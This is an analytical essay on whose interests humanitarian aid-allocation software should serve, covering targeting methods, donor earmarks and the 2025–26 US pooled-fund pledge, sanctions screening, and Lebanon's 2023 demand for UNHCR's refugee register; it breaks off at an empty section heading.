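# Whose wishes should AI that allocates humanitarian aid serve?

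## How humanitarian aid is shared out, and where software decides

Humanitarian aid is food, cash, shelter, clean water and medical care for people in wars, disasters and epidemics. Governments pay for most of it. They give the money to charities and to United Nations agencies, such as the World Food Programme (WFP) and the refugee agency UNHCR, which deliver the aid themselves or through local groups. The money does not cover everyone in need, so at every stage somebody has to choose who gets help. Agencies now do much of that work with software: databases of recipients (people who receive or seek aid), programs that recognise faces or fingerprints, and formulas that rank households by poverty.

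People in the sector often call all of this AI, but much of it is simpler. A fixed rule is a condition somebody wrote down, such as "every household with a child under five qualifies". A statistical model is a formula whose weights an analyst estimated from a survey. In machine learning, a computer fits the model to large amounts of data, such as photographs or phone records, and often nobody can say why one record scored higher than another. The difference matters to people who want to contest a result, because they can read a rule and dispute it.

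A principal is a party whose wishes a system should serve. Aid software has four possible principals: the donor, the agency, the recipients, and the government or other authority in charge of the territory. That authority may be de facto, meaning that it governs without being the recognised government, as the Houthis do in northern Yemen.

### The norms that agencies accept

In December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/182, which set up the UN's present system for coordinating relief. The resolution's annex requires aid to follow the principles of humanity, neutrality and impartiality but does not define them, so agencies take their working definitions largely from the Red Cross movement. Humanity is the duty to relieve suffering wherever it occurs. Impartiality means giving aid by need alone, the most urgent first, without discrimination. Neutrality means not taking sides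 in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. INEE's *Humanitarian principles*, a glossary entry from an education network, records that the Assembly added a fourth principle, independence, in resolution 58/114 of December 2003. An agency is independent when it keeps its humanitarian aims separate from the political, economic or military aims of others, including its donors.

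Under the 1991 annex, agencies must also respect national sovereignty and should work with the consent of the affected country. ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, lists this among the resolution's twelve guiding principles. The UN Economic and Social Council's resolution *Strengthening of the coordination of emergency humanitarian assistance of the United Nations* (2003) recognises that the affected state has the primary role in starting, organising and carrying out aid. So under the UN's own rules, an agency should take no side in a government's war and also work with that government's permission. This causes little trouble in a flood, but it does in a civil war, because the government is one of the sides.

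"Do no harm" entered the humanitarian field separately, through Mary Anderson's book *Do No Harm: How Aid Can Support Peace – or War* (1999). Anderson argued that aid delivered into a conflict becomes part of the conflict. Fighters steal it or tax it. Aid that favours one group deepens the division between groups. Food from abroad frees a warring party to spend its own money on weapons, and imported goods upset local prices and wages. An agency that negotiates with an armed commander also gives that commander some legitimacy.

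Agencies now use the phrase more widely, for the norm that aid should not expose people to new danger or worsen the conflict around them. The research group Caribou applies it to software in *User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems*, and counts technical failures that delay or cancel a distribution among the harms. By that reading, an agency can breach the norm by leaking a list of names or by installing a fingerprint reader that breaks on ration day.

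### Before anyone meets the family

Suppose a family of six has fled fighting and now sleeps in a school building two districts from home. Months before an aid worker writes down the family's name, other people have already made many of the decisions that affect its chances of getting aid.

Each December the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, adds up the aid plans for individual countries and asks donors to pay for them. For 2026 it counted 239 million people in need and planned to help 135 million of them, for $33 billion. Within that plan, it prioritized a narrower one that would spend $23 billion on the 87 million people whose lives were most at risk. In *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*, OCHA wrote that funding cuts had forced "excruciating decisions", which it defended by the principle of impartiality, which puts the most urgent cases first. Even the full plan left out 104 million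 people whom OCHA counted as in need, before any software had scored households.

Official development assistance, the standard measure of government aid, fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, according to OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). This was the largest annual fall on record, and the United States accounted for three quarters of it. The humanitarian part fell faster, by 35.8%, to $15.5 billion. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (June 2026) projects that humanitarian aid in 2026 will be 40.3% below its 2024 level, which would mean that most of the fall had come by the end of 2025. The projection assumes that each donor keeps giving the same share of its budget to humanitarian work as in 2024, which may not hold.

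On 7 December 2026 the UN appealed for $37 billion to help 148 million people in 41 countries during 2027. The UN also said that agencies had reached 95 million people in 2026, while 31 million people with severe needs had received nothing (Global Issues, *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027*, 2026). Agencies reached more than the 87 million people in the priority plan, which suggests that lack of money was not the only reason others went without. OCHA blames both underfunding and lack of access.

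It is unclear how much of the money requested for 2026 arrived. On the same day, Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion as Ebola, El Niño fuel needs* (2026) put the 2026 appeal at about 71% funded, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) put it at 45%. The percentages may be based on different totals. Receipts worth 45% of the full $33 billion would be about 65% of the $23 billion plan, which would explain most of the difference.

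Aid organisations dispute the narrowing. Concern Worldwide (2025) called it a symptom of underfunding and warned that people whose needs are not yet extreme will reach that point if nobody helps them now. It also pointed out that the UN's count of people in need was lower than a few years earlier, although conditions had worsened. If that is right, the count already partly reflects a decision about whom to help, and so does every later ranking based on it.

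At this stage software mostly forecasts. WFP's HungerMap estimates hunger where surveyors cannot safely go, using predictive models and data such as market prices and satellite images. UNHCR's Project Jetson trained a machine-learning model on rainfall, river levels, market prices and remittances to predict displacement in Somalia. No one has to follow these forecasts, and a donor can fund another country instead or restrict its money to one district. The host government can withhold consent, and a de facto authority can close the road. Families who need the aid cannot overrule any of them, and probably do not know that the decision is being made.

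### Registration and the search for duplicates

The family starts at a registration desk, where staff record names, ages, place of origin and who belongs to the household. A charity may stop there, while UNHCR interviews people who seek refugee status and records much more. Agencies do not turn anyone away for missing papers, because they know that people flee without them.

A fingerprint or iris scan often follows. Software turns the scan into a biometric template, a numerical summary of the finger or eye, and scores its similarity to the templates already on file. Somebody has to choose the score above which two records count as one person. If this threshold is too high, the software misses people who registered twice, and if it is too low, the software treats strangers as the same person. Fingerprint and iris systems have traditionally compared patterns that engineers specified by hand,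 while modern face recognition uses machine learning. Agencies ask for consent before the scan, but Caribou notes doubts about how informed it is, and a family that needs the ration can't easily refuse. Registration staff can correct a name or override a failed scan if the agency's procedures allow it.

Machine learning is most established in deduplication, the search for people who appear in the register more than once. WFP staff used to compare fingerprint records and spreadsheets by hand. The agency's Enterprise Deduplication Service now compares names and photographs, and will later compare fingerprints, to flag pairs of records that seem to belong to one person. A staff member checks each pair and decides. WFP's *Every meal counts* reports that a pilot in Mali saved more than $431,000 in six months of 2025, and projects savings of at least $4.7 million in 2026, enough for about 6.7 million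 meals at 70 cents each. WFP has also piloted the service in seven other countries, including Afghanistan and Somalia.

Duplicate registrations are often innocent. If a family moves twice and two clerks spell its name differently, it can end up in the database twice. A flag from the software is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and human review matters. WFP's figures show how much money was saved, but not how many flagged pairs turned out to be different people. That number would matter to a displaced family if a cousin with a similar face had registered the week before. The agency makes the final decision on each pair, but donors can influence the process indirectly by making a register free of duplicates a condition of funding.

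### Choosing households

Targeting means choosing which people or households receive aid, and how much. Agencies have several methods and usually combine them.

The crudest way to target aid is by geography. An agency picks the worst-hit districts and helps everyone there, or picks districts first and households afterwards. It may choose the districts by a fixed rule or from a statistical map of poverty. Geographic targeting needs no information about individual families, but it misses poor people who live in better-off places. Targeting by category also uses a fixed rule, such as helping households that have small children, a disabled member or a woman at the head. Recipients can understand such a rule and check whether the agency applied it, but it can include widows who are comfortable and leave out healthy couples who are starving.

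A proxy means test tries to get closer to poverty itself. Few families in a crisis can document an income, so the test estimates their standard of living from things that are easy to observe. Analysts first survey a sample of households in detail, recording what each one consumes along with its size, housing, schooling and belongings. They then fit a formula of this kind:

estimated consumption = b₀ + b₁ × (household size) + b₂ × (metal roof: 1 or 0) + b₃ × (head of household finished school: 1 or 0) + …

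The weights b₁, b₂ and so on are chosen to best reproduce consumption in the sample. For every other household, an enumerator collects only the short list of traits, the formula estimates consumption, and the agency helps those whose estimate falls below a cut-off. Once analysts have built the statistical model, it works like a fixed rule. It responds slowly to events. A family that lost its harvest last week still has the same roof and schooling, and a family sleeping in a school building has no roof of its own to record.

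Under community targeting, neighbours or local leaders name the poorest households, and software only stores the list. Neighbours know who lost their harvest, but they may leave out people they dislike, and a newly arrived family may have nobody to speak for it. In *AllotNet* (2026), Mark Nowak, a developer of allocation software, describes the method as trading accuracy for legitimacy.

The newest method applies machine learning to data that people produce without meaning to. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a cash programme in Togo trained a model on survey answers and mobile-phone records to find which patterns of phone use went with poverty, then used it to rank phone users who had not been surveyed. The method is fast and cheap per household, but it cannot score families without a phone.

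All of these methods make two kinds of mistake. Suppose a settlement has 100 households, 30 of them are poor enough to be eligible, and the agency has money for 30 places. If a model picks 30 households and 14 of them are eligible, it has included 16 ineligible households and left out 16 eligible ones.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Not eligible | 16 | 54 | 70 |
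| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Exclusion error is the share of eligible households that the method leaves out, here 16 of 30, or 53%. Inclusion error is the share of selected households that were not eligible, also 16 of 30. The two match because there are as many places as eligible households, so for each eligible household left out, an ineligible one gets a place. (Nowak cites the same 53% for the phone-based programme in Togo.) Some writers calculate inclusion error as a share of all ineligible households instead, which would give 16 of 70, or 23%, so comparisons between studies need care.

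The model's error rate of 53% is better than chance. A lottery choosing 30 households would pick nine eligible ones on average, an error rate of 70%, while the model picks 14.

The budget also affects the error rates. If the 30 places are cut to 15 and a perfect model gives all of them to eligible households, inclusion error drops to zero, but 15 of the 30 eligible households still get nothing, an exclusion error of 50%. Better software cannot reduce this error because there are too few places. When donors cut funds and agencies respond by ranking households more finely, part of what recipients experience as a mistake by the system is due to the lack of money.

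The agency sets the cut-off score and can overrule the ranking by moving a household by hand. The donor in effect fixes the number of places, and an authority can press for names to be added or removed. Nowak proposes a firmer rule, under which software may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone by itself. Nowak has so far trained the accompanying model only on an invented population. The rule is sensible as far as it goes, but if there are 30 places, the household ranked 31st still goes without unless someone moves it up, and staff short of time may not do that. Caribou warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer even against one's own judgement.

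Nowak also says that at today's budgets nobody could set priorities on this scale by hand. That seems too strong, since agencies can choose recipients by category or have neighbours select them without a predictive model. Agencies need software to manage millions of records, but how far it should also rank people is a separate decision.

### Collection, complaints and the copy of the list

A family selected for aid must show on distribution day that it is the family on the list. A paper ration card may be enough. Elsewhere a reader checks a fingerprint or iris against a stored template, or a shopkeeper sends a one-time code to the recipient's phone. Some cash programmes require a fingerprint every month to keep the payment card active. Newer systems put a digital token on a phone or a printed code on a card, which a vendor can verify without seeing any personal details. At this stage the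 software only checks whether the person matches the record, but someone wrongly rejected misses a meal. Refugees in Kenya's Kakuma camp have complained repeatedly that scanners fail to recognise them and delay their cash. Staff can let such a person through if the agency gives them another way to confirm identity, but if the scan is the only way, they have to send the person home.

A family that misses out can complain, usually at a help desk or through a hotline. The software usually follows a fixed workflow that logs the complaint and passes it on. The agency then rules on its own decision. Staff can explain a score based on a category rule in a sentence, but if the score came from phone records, they may have nothing else to tell the family. The family also has little recourse outside the agency. European data-protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, but Caribou points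 out that UN agencies are not subject to most such law.

The family normally also consents to the agency sharing its basic details with partner organisations, so that the charity running the clinic need not register everyone again. Banks and phone companies need names to pay out cash, host governments want to know who is in their country, and donors want evidence that the people on the list exist. The software does little more than export a file or answer a query from another system. On paper, the agency decides who gets access, but an authority that controls the roads can demand the data in exchange for letting a convoy through. Nobody can reverse this step, unlike the others. Once a ministry or militia has a copy of the register, no agency can recall it, whereas staff can restore a household that a formula wrongly dropped.

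### Whose instruction?

Someone has to choose the goal that allocation software pursues. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist, has distinguished three possible goals: helping those who are worst off before receiving aid, those who will be best off afterwards, or those who gain the most. If a parcel would raise one family from 20 to 25 on some scale of welfare and another from 40 to 60, the first goal picks the first family, and the other two pick the second. The principle of impartiality, which puts the most urgent cases first, points towards the first goal. A donor who wants the greatest effect per dollar may prefer the third.

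*Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on such algorithms and found that only about a third gave any ethical consideration to the choice of goal. Most of the papers concern hospitals and just two concern welfare payments, so they are indirect evidence about aid. But hospitals have more developed ethics procedures than most relief operations, so there is no obvious reason to expect designers of aid software to consider the ethics of their goals more often.

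Doing what the user wants is a common answer to what an AI system should do, and it works well enough when the user is obvious, as with a person using a word processor. In the settlement, several parties could count as the user. The person at the keyboard is a registration clerk on a short contract, the agency wrote the clerk's instructions, a donor is paying for the server, and the ministry has asked for the list. The family wants to eat, and it may badly want the ministry not to learn where it is. Somebody has to settle which of them is the user before that answer can determine whether the system should grant the ministry's request or refuse it.

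## The case for serving donors

The donor has the simplest claim to be the user the AI serves, since it pays for the food and often for the server. A donor government also spends money that taxpayers were required to give it, and its officials answer to a legislature for where that money went. The UN's aid chief, Tom Fletcher, accepted this when the United States pledged $2 billion in December 2025, writing in *OCHA-managed humanitarian funds receive landmark US$2 billion contribution from United States* that "US taxpayers deserve to know how their support is used".

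### Public money and stolen food

The best evidence for serving donors comes from their own auditors. USAID was the main American aid agency until the government dismantled it in 2025, and its inspector general still investigates what happened to its money. Many of the cases concern diversion, in which someone takes or redirects aid before it reaches the intended people. According to the inspector general's *U.S. Foreign Assistance Top Management Challenges* (2026), a security force and camp officials in Syria redirected food from displaced people to groups with terrorist links. In another case, prosecutors charged a Syrian man with diverting more than $9 million to an organisation affiliated with al-Qaeda.

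The inspector general also complains that UN agencies seldom report misconduct directly to its office, and sometimes report it late or not at all. UN investigators looked into whether staff of UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees, had joined the attacks on Israel of 7 October 2023. They at first blacked out the names in their report, so the Americans had to identify the staff themselves.

In 2024 the United States gave about $19.5 billion to international organisations, and WFP received the most, $4.2 billion. That March, Congress told the State Department to seek written agreements giving inspectors access to these organisations' financial data. By December 2025 the department had not secured one, according to State OIG's *Best Practices for Oversight of International Organizations* (2026). US prosecutors also cannot charge the organisations' staff for what they do in their official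 duties. A legislature that can do so little after a loss has good reason to want controls built into the allocation system beforehand.

The argument should also persuade someone who doesn't care about taxpayers. People usually still eat food that has been stolen, but the thief decides who gets it and may sell it to buy weapons. An agency that wants to feed the hungriest families therefore needs to know whether the food reached them.

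Donors also predict that a donor who cannot verify delivery will stop paying. The American record only partly supports this. Washington excluded Afghanistan and Yemen from its December pledge, citing diversion, but it promised the $2 billion in the same month that its own inspectors found it had no access agreements. US humanitarian contributions to the UN had already fallen from $14.1 billion in 2024 to about $3.4 billion in 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *US pledges $2 billion in new UN model for delivery of humanitarian* (2025). The complaints about the UN in the U.S. Department of State's *More Lives Saved for Fewer Taxpayer Dollars* (2025) include duplication, "ideological creep" and work against American interests, as well as theft. Better verification would remove only one of the reasons for cutting aid.

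### Earmarks and the December 2025 pledge

Donors' wishes enter aid software through earmarks, verification requirements and sanctions screening. None of these needs machine learning.

An earmark restricts a grant to a country, a district or a group of people. In software it is a fixed rule that runs before any ranking. Suppose the agency in the settlement has 30 places, and a donor pays for ten of them on condition that they go to refugees from across the border. If only four of the 30 neediest households are refugees, the agency has to go further down the list to find six more, and six needier local households lose their places. If ten or more of the 30 are refugees, the earmark changes nothing, because the agency can spend its other money on the rest. An earmark distorts a ranking by need most when one donor supplies most of the budget.

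The United States now supplies most of the money in the UN's pooled funds, which combine several donors' contributions for UN officials to divide. The pledge that Fletcher welcomed goes into these funds. It covered 17 countries and the UN's global emergency fund, according to the United Nations' *Noon briefing of 29 December 2025* (2025).

Sources disagree about whether the money is earmarked. InterAction's *U.N. Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms* (2026), a briefing from an alliance of American charities, says that the agreement doesn't allow earmarking and that the UN coordinator in each country decides. The State Department, however, promised "negative earmarks" and alignment with American priorities. In Devex's *State channeling much of aid via UN Office for Coordination of Humanitarian* (2026), Courtney Blake, who used to manage USAID's relationship with OCHA, objects that "these aren't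 functioning like pooled funds". The two sides seem to be describing different stages. The US tells OCHA which countries are eligible and OCHA takes over from there, according to RealClearWorld's *Trump Administration Should Scrap Its New UN Deal* (2026), which attacks the deal for giving away too much control. Within those countries, OCHA has told its staff to spend the money on people in the two most severe categories of need.

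The list of countries does not look like a ranking by need. In InterAction's February 2026 table, Sudan had the largest allocation, $200 million. El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras together had $150 million, as much as the Democratic Republic of Congo, although none of the three had a UN humanitarian response plan. Yemen, Afghanistan and Gaza had nothing. The National's *US pledges $2 billion for UN humanitarian aid as Donald Trump warns* (2025) reports that Jeremy Lewin, the American official who signed the agreement, said the US had to prevent aid from being diverted to the Taliban and other groups that it designates as terrorist. Lewin also promised more attention to aid for Gaza as the truce plan advanced.

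Diversion cannot be the whole explanation, because USAID's inspectors had also found it in Syria and Ethiopia, which received $150 million and $100 million in the table. Who governs the territory, or who would gain from a theft, also seems to matter.

The agreement also requires the UN to pass on credible allegations of fraud within 30 days, according to *Inside US-UN plan to remake funding for humanitarian crises* (Lynch, 2026). InterAction adds that OCHA must report every quarter on how it uses the money in each country. The table lists $200 million for monitoring and other costs, the same amount as for Sudan.

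In May 2026 the United States added $1.8 billion, bringing the total to $3.8 billion. By then the first $2 billion had helped agencies reach 14.4 million people in four months, according to UN Geneva's *UN welcomes $1.8 billion US boost for humanitarian operations* (2026). The State Department had said it expected to eventually send all its UN humanitarian money through the pooled funds, but in June it gave $800 million directly to the World Food Programme, according to the agency's *WFP welcomes announcement of major U.S. contribution as global hunger reaches record*.

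Under the reporting rule, OCHA told the State Department of 48 cases of fraud, diversion and other obstacles in 18 countries between April and June, and marked 22 as resolved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio's plan to trust UN with US-funded aid faces security threats* (2026). The count is a poor measure of how much aid went missing, because it includes no sums and honest reporting would raise it.

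Other money has gone to the places Washington left out. In October the UN's emergency fund released $150 million for 12 crises, including those in Afghanistan, Yemen and the Palestinian territory, according to Xinhua's *UN allocates 160 mln USD for humanitarian aid in 12 humanitarian countries* (2026). That is a small sum compared with $3.8 billion.

### Proof of delivery

A verification requirement obliges the agency to show that aid arrived. State OIG recommends that US agreements require access to accounts and project sites, spot checks, and checks after distribution. It also repeats a list of fraud risks from Congress's audit office, including doing too little to verify recipients' data. An agency can meet most of these demands with a database that holds one record per household and logs each collection of aid. Some donors also want proof that the right person collected the food, so the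 agency may add fingerprint or iris matching, though whether this reduces theft is disputed.

Verification can affect impartiality by changing who gets aid, even though it does not tell the system whom to choose. If a donor judges an agency by its verified deliveries, the agency has a reason to prefer families with papers and to work where monitors can travel, which is often not where the neediest families are.

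Much of the checking can also happen outside the allocation system. USAID's inspectors concluded that the agency might have noticed the widespread theft of food in Ethiopia earlier with more thorough monitoring, and that too few staff were managing the grants. An independent monitor who visits warehouses and interviews a random sample of families needs only a short list of names, so a donor can trace its money without receiving the whole register.

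### Checking names against a sanctions list

Governments and the UN keep lists of people and groups under sanctions, many of them for terrorism. Donor officials have to obey these laws, and few would want to explain to a legislature why they let public money go to a listed commander. Some donors therefore require agencies to screen final recipients by checking each person's name against the lists. Vetting involves a deeper background check, which the donor may ask for the names to do itself.

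Screening software usually compares names and, where available, dates of birth. It has to allow for different spellings, because clerks write the same Arabic or Somali name in several ways in Latin letters. Simple versions use fixed rules, while others calculate a similarity score with a statistical model or machine learning. As in the search for duplicates, someone sets the threshold for a possible match, and a staff member should review each match.

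Most matches are likely to be wrong, because listed people are rare. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 recipients, five of whom are on a list. If the software catches all five and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it produces about 500 false matches, and about 99% of the people it flags are not on the list.

Suppose one of the 500 is the father of the family in the school building. The agency holds back the ration while it checks. He could clear himself with a document showing a different birthplace or date of birth, but the family fled without papers. All six of them go without food, though at most one is on the list. If the donor did the vetting, the agency's staff may not know why he failed and so can't tell him. A rumour that he is a suspected terrorist could also put him in danger from neighbours or soldiers.

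Many humanitarian organisations refuse to screen aid recipients, even when screening would correctly identify someone on a sanctions list. IASC's *Considerations on Screening/Vetting Persons in Need of Humanitarian Assistance* (2023), a policy paper from the committee that coordinates UN agencies and charities, sets out their reasons. Impartiality means giving aid according to need alone, so a starving man should get food even if he is listed. The committee argues that sanctions were never meant to deprive people of this aid. It cites UN Security Council resolution 2664 of 2022, which permits humanitarian aid even if people under UN sanctions benefit incidentally, though it also calls on agencies to take reasonable steps to limit that benefit. If communities come to think that an agency passes names to foreign governments, they may stop trusting it or attack its staff. Some charities have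 switched from cash to goods to avoid a screening clause, although the committee considers cash less likely to be diverted than goods carried across a conflict zone.

In December 2021 France's foreign ministry tried to require charities that ran projects abroad with French public money to screen everyone who received funds, including staff, suppliers and final recipients. The government told the National Assembly that it would not require checks on final recipients in crisis zones or emergencies if the project was in a sector covered by UN humanitarian plans. So the rule mainly affected longer-term development work. This fits the committee's finding that most screening demands come from development and "stabilization" donors. But the same charity often does both development and emergency work in one town.

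Coordination SUD, a federation of French charities, and seven other organisations sued in February 2022, arguing that the ministry had gone beyond the law. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, annulled the guidelines on 10 February 2023. According to Coordination SUD's *Screening guidelines for international aid repealed by the French Supreme Court* (2023), the court held that no law required charities to screen and that public donors could not make grants conditional on it. The court decided the case on the ministry's lack of legal authority, not on the impartiality argument, so the French parliament could presumably still legislate for screening.

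### Does paying entitle a donor to set the ranking?

Accountability is a strong reason to tell donors where their money went, but a much weaker reason to let them decide which family gets help first. An auditor can confirm that 30 places went to the 30 neediest households as easily as that they went to 30 households the donor preferred. Taxpayers are entitled to audited accounts of the public hospitals they fund, but nobody concludes from this that the finance ministry should choose the next patient.

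It is also hard to say what "the donor" wants. The inspectors general want access and records. The State Department wants fast, life-saving aid that also serves American interests. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Primorac (2026) argues in *State Department Must Stop Funding Radical U.N. "Humanitarian" Agency* that the department should stop funding OCHA until it accepts the president's bans on funding abortion and work on gender and climate. All of them appeal to the taxpayer. Someone would still have to choose which of these aims a system built to serve the donor should follow, and that choice could change after an election.

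In Stockholm in 2003, a group of donors including the United States adopted the principles of Good Humanitarian Donorship. They promised to allocate humanitarian money in proportion to need, based on needs assessments, and to explore ways of loosening their earmarks. A donor that asks software to favour its allies therefore goes against its own commitment as well as the agency's.

Donors can reply that the principles are voluntary and do not require every donor to fund every crisis. If the United States pays for Sudan, others can pay for Yemen. This works when other donors have the money. But by June the United States had provided about three quarters of the $2.73 billion paid into the UN's pooled funds in 2026, according to Primorac's figures, and most large donors are cutting back.

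A better reply is that need matters only if aid can reach it. Suppose a dollar delivered in district A does 10 units of good and a dollar delivered in district B does 6, but thieves take half of what goes to A and a tenth of what goes to B. A dollar sent to A then does 10 × 0.5 = 5 units of good, and a dollar sent to B does 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. The donor is right to prefer B, and an agency that ignores theft will help fewer people. But this reasoning requires the donor to estimate the losses in each place and discount the value of aid there in proportion. It would not justify giving a whole country nothing because of who governs it, unless nearly all the aid was being stolen or the theft was making the war worse.

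Donors can also refuse to pay, and an agency that loses its largest donor may have to stop helping millions of people. That is a serious reason to compromise with them. But a ministry that withholds permits or a militia at a checkpoint can also stop the food. If an agency lets donors shape the ranking because they could end the programme, it needs some other reason to refuse the militia the same influence.

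## The case for serving governments and armed groups that control territory

Host governments are responsible for the people who receive aid, and they will still be responsible after the agency has left. That responsibility gives them a better claim to influence than their power to stop a convoy does.

### The sovereignty argument

In resolution 46/182, the UN General Assembly made each state responsible, before anyone else, for helping people caught in emergencies within its borders. The resolution bases the state's primary role in organising aid on this duty, but it bases the requirement that foreign agencies obtain the state's consent on respect for its sovereignty and territorial integrity.

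Governments also argue that a state is entitled to know who is on its territory. Abdallah Bou Habib, then Lebanon's caretaker foreign minister, called the handover of refugee data "a sovereign right, similar to that of other countries", according to The National's *Lebanon says UN agency to share data on Syrian refugees*. He had a point, since a federal office registers asylum seekers in Germany and few people find it odd that the government has their names. UNHCR itself tells refugees in Lebanon that the government has a "legitimate interest to know who is on its territory".

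Finally, whoever keeps the register has power over the people in it. A UNHCR registration certificate is one of the grounds on which a Syrian can obtain legal residency in Lebanon, according to *Syrians in Lebanon*, a report from the EU's asylum agency. A foreign agency's records can affect who may lawfully live in the country, as well as who gets cash. Lebanese voters cannot remove the people who keep those records, and Lebanese courts normally have no authority over them.

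A government could conclude from these arguments that agencies should consult it, give it a copy of the register, or let it decide which families get aid first. Each conclusion needs its own justification. Lebanon's dispute with UNHCR was about the register.

### Lebanon and the UNHCR register

In 2023 the Lebanese government estimated that the country hosted 1.5 million Syrians, about a quarter of the population, while its economy was collapsing. UNHCR had formally registered some 785,000 of them, according to its *Annual Results Report 2023 Lebanon* (2024). Lebanon has not ratified the 1951 Refugee Convention, and in 2015 it told UNHCR to stop registering new arrivals, though UNHCR still recorded many of them.

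In late April 2023 Lebanese ministers and security officials called on UNHCR to hand over its data on Syrians. The foreign ministry then suspended visas and other paperwork for UNHCR staff and blocked aid shipments for refugees, according to LBCI's *Diplomatic 'back-and-forth' leads to agreement on refugee data handover* (2023). Unnamed diplomatic sources told the broadcaster that this pressure and shrinking refugee budgets had sped up a deal. LBCI also reported that UNHCR had at first wanted permanent residence for the refugees in return, but that the final agreement did not include this condition. An earlier foreign minister had applied similar pressure in 2018 by freezing residence permits for UNHCR's international staff.

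UNHCR and Lebanon reached agreement on 8 August 2023. In the *Statement on Data-sharing agreement* (2023), UNHCR's head of legal affairs said that Lebanon had promised not to use the data for purposes contrary to international law and had reaffirmed non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to a country where they face torture or other serious harm.

Officials gave different purposes for the data. A Lebanese diplomatic source said that General Security, the agency that issues residence permits, would compare the names of aid recipients with those of people crossing the Syrian border, on the grounds that someone who often goes back to Syria is not in danger there (L'Orient Today's *UNHCR agrees to provide Lebanon with data on Syrian refugees*). Bou Habib added that catching such people would leave more for those who deserved it. This is a reasonable aim, although a refugee who is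 in danger there might still cross once to bury a parent. But security sources told LBCI that General Security would examine each person's legal status and take "the necessary legal actions", which sounds more like immigration enforcement.

That autumn Bou Habib gave UNHCR until the end of the month to deliver the data. Many of the people in the register had fled the Syrian government. Two days before he set the deadline, Bou Habib had agreed in Damascus to hold meetings with that government about returning refugees, according to L'Orient Today's *Lebanon will not tolerate delays in UN data submission*.

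UNHCR transferred the data to General Security on 5 December. For each person, the agency's list of what it shared contains:

- the UNHCR identification number, the name in Arabic and in English, and the parents' first names
- sex, date of birth and the governorate in Lebanon where the person lived
- the identification number of the head of household and the person's relationship to them
- a photograph, for "manual verification".

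UNHCR withheld refugees' contact details in Lebanon and their personal histories, including where in Syria they came from. The list it shared with Lebanon also contains no fingerprints, iris scans or dates of entry. UNHCR's *Update on Data Sharing*, sent to refugees by WhatsApp, promised that Lebanon would not pass the data to anyone else, including the Syrian government.

The transfer did not require AI, since UNHCR only had to export part of a database. A fixed rule could also compare the file with border records by looking for the same name, parents and date of birth. "Manual verification" means that an official compares the picture with the person, but anyone who holds a photograph can run face-recognition software on it, and only Lebanon's promise prevented that.

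The day before the transfer, the Access Center for Human Rights questioned such promises in its *Urgent statement* (2023), complaining that the terms were secret and that UNHCR had not specified which data it would share. The group had documented 761 forced deportations from Lebanon between January and November 2023. Its cases of detention and deportation included activists and Syrian army deserters. UNHCR's own annual report also describes summary deportations by the Lebanese army that year. As of January 2019, Lebanon had no data protection authority that could have enforced the agreement, according to Privacy International's *State of Privacy Lebanon* (2019).

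The group also doubted that refugees had consented. In messages that year, UNHCR reminded refugees that it had warned them at first contact that it might need to share their basic details. That warning is weak evidence of consent, because refugees who object to UNHCR's use of their data no longer qualify for its aid.

### The missing column

In May 2024 UNHCR's representative, Ivo Freijsen, wrote to Lebanon's interior ministry to criticise its treatment of Syrians. Bou Habib summoned him, demanded that he withdraw the letter, and set another end-of-month deadline for the data. L'Orient Today's *Lebanon's cabinet wins a round against UNHCR* cites a senior cabinet source who said that Freijsen would have to leave the country if he did not comply. UNHCR withdrew the letter. The newspaper pointed out that the authorities accusing UNHCR of withholding data had themselves told it to stop registering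 people.

In June the information minister called the December file incomplete because it lacked dates of entry. The head of General Security, Elias Baissari, threatened a "Plan B", in which his staff would collect the data from Syrians applying for residence permits and refuse permits to anyone who withheld it. UNHCR replied that it had fulfilled the 2023 agreement but would discuss the new request (L'Orient Today's *UNHCR data*).

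General Security planned to deport Syrians who had arrived after 2015 and had no work permit or residency, according to Kataeb's *General Security Takes Action on Syrian Refugee Data Amid UNHCR Stalling*, an article on a Lebanese party's website. The article says this could halve the Syrian population in Lebanon. If the file had included dates of entry, officials could have used it to identify people who arrived after 2015. UNHCR probably protected more people by leaving the dates out than by obtaining the written promises.

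Even the size of the file is uncertain. The party's article says the file listed 1,486,000 people, while Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon Seeks to Deport Half of Syrian Refugees to their Homeland*, which draws on the same security sources, says 486,000. The larger number fits better with LBCI's report that UNHCR had records of about 1.56 million Syrians, so the smaller one may be missing its first digit.

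Baissari's plan is also the best defence of the transfer, because it suggests that the state could have collected the names without UNHCR. This defence is only partly convincing. General Security presumably already had files on the 20% of refugees who had legal residency in 2023, but the other 80% had the most to fear from the transfer, because they had no permit and the state was less likely to know about them.

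Lebanon deported at least 5,678 Syrians between January and October 2024 and another 7,047 between February and June 2025, according to EUAA's *7.6.4. Return procedures*. We can't infer from these figures that the file led to deportations, because the army's raids began before the transfer and a soldier at a checkpoint can see that someone has no permit without consulting UNHCR's records.

The danger also changed. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, many refugees went home, and during 2025 UNHCR (2026) closed the records of 501,603 Syrians whom it knew or presumed to have returned. But about 132,000 others have fled to Lebanon since the fall, including Alawites, Shiites, Druze and Christians, according to Israelnetz's *Seit Al-Assads Sturz* (2026). Data that could have endangered a deserter in 2023 may now be harmless to him, but the same details may endanger an Alawite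 who fled recently. An agency that hands over a register cannot know who will be in power when somebody uses it.

### Whose consent does the law require?

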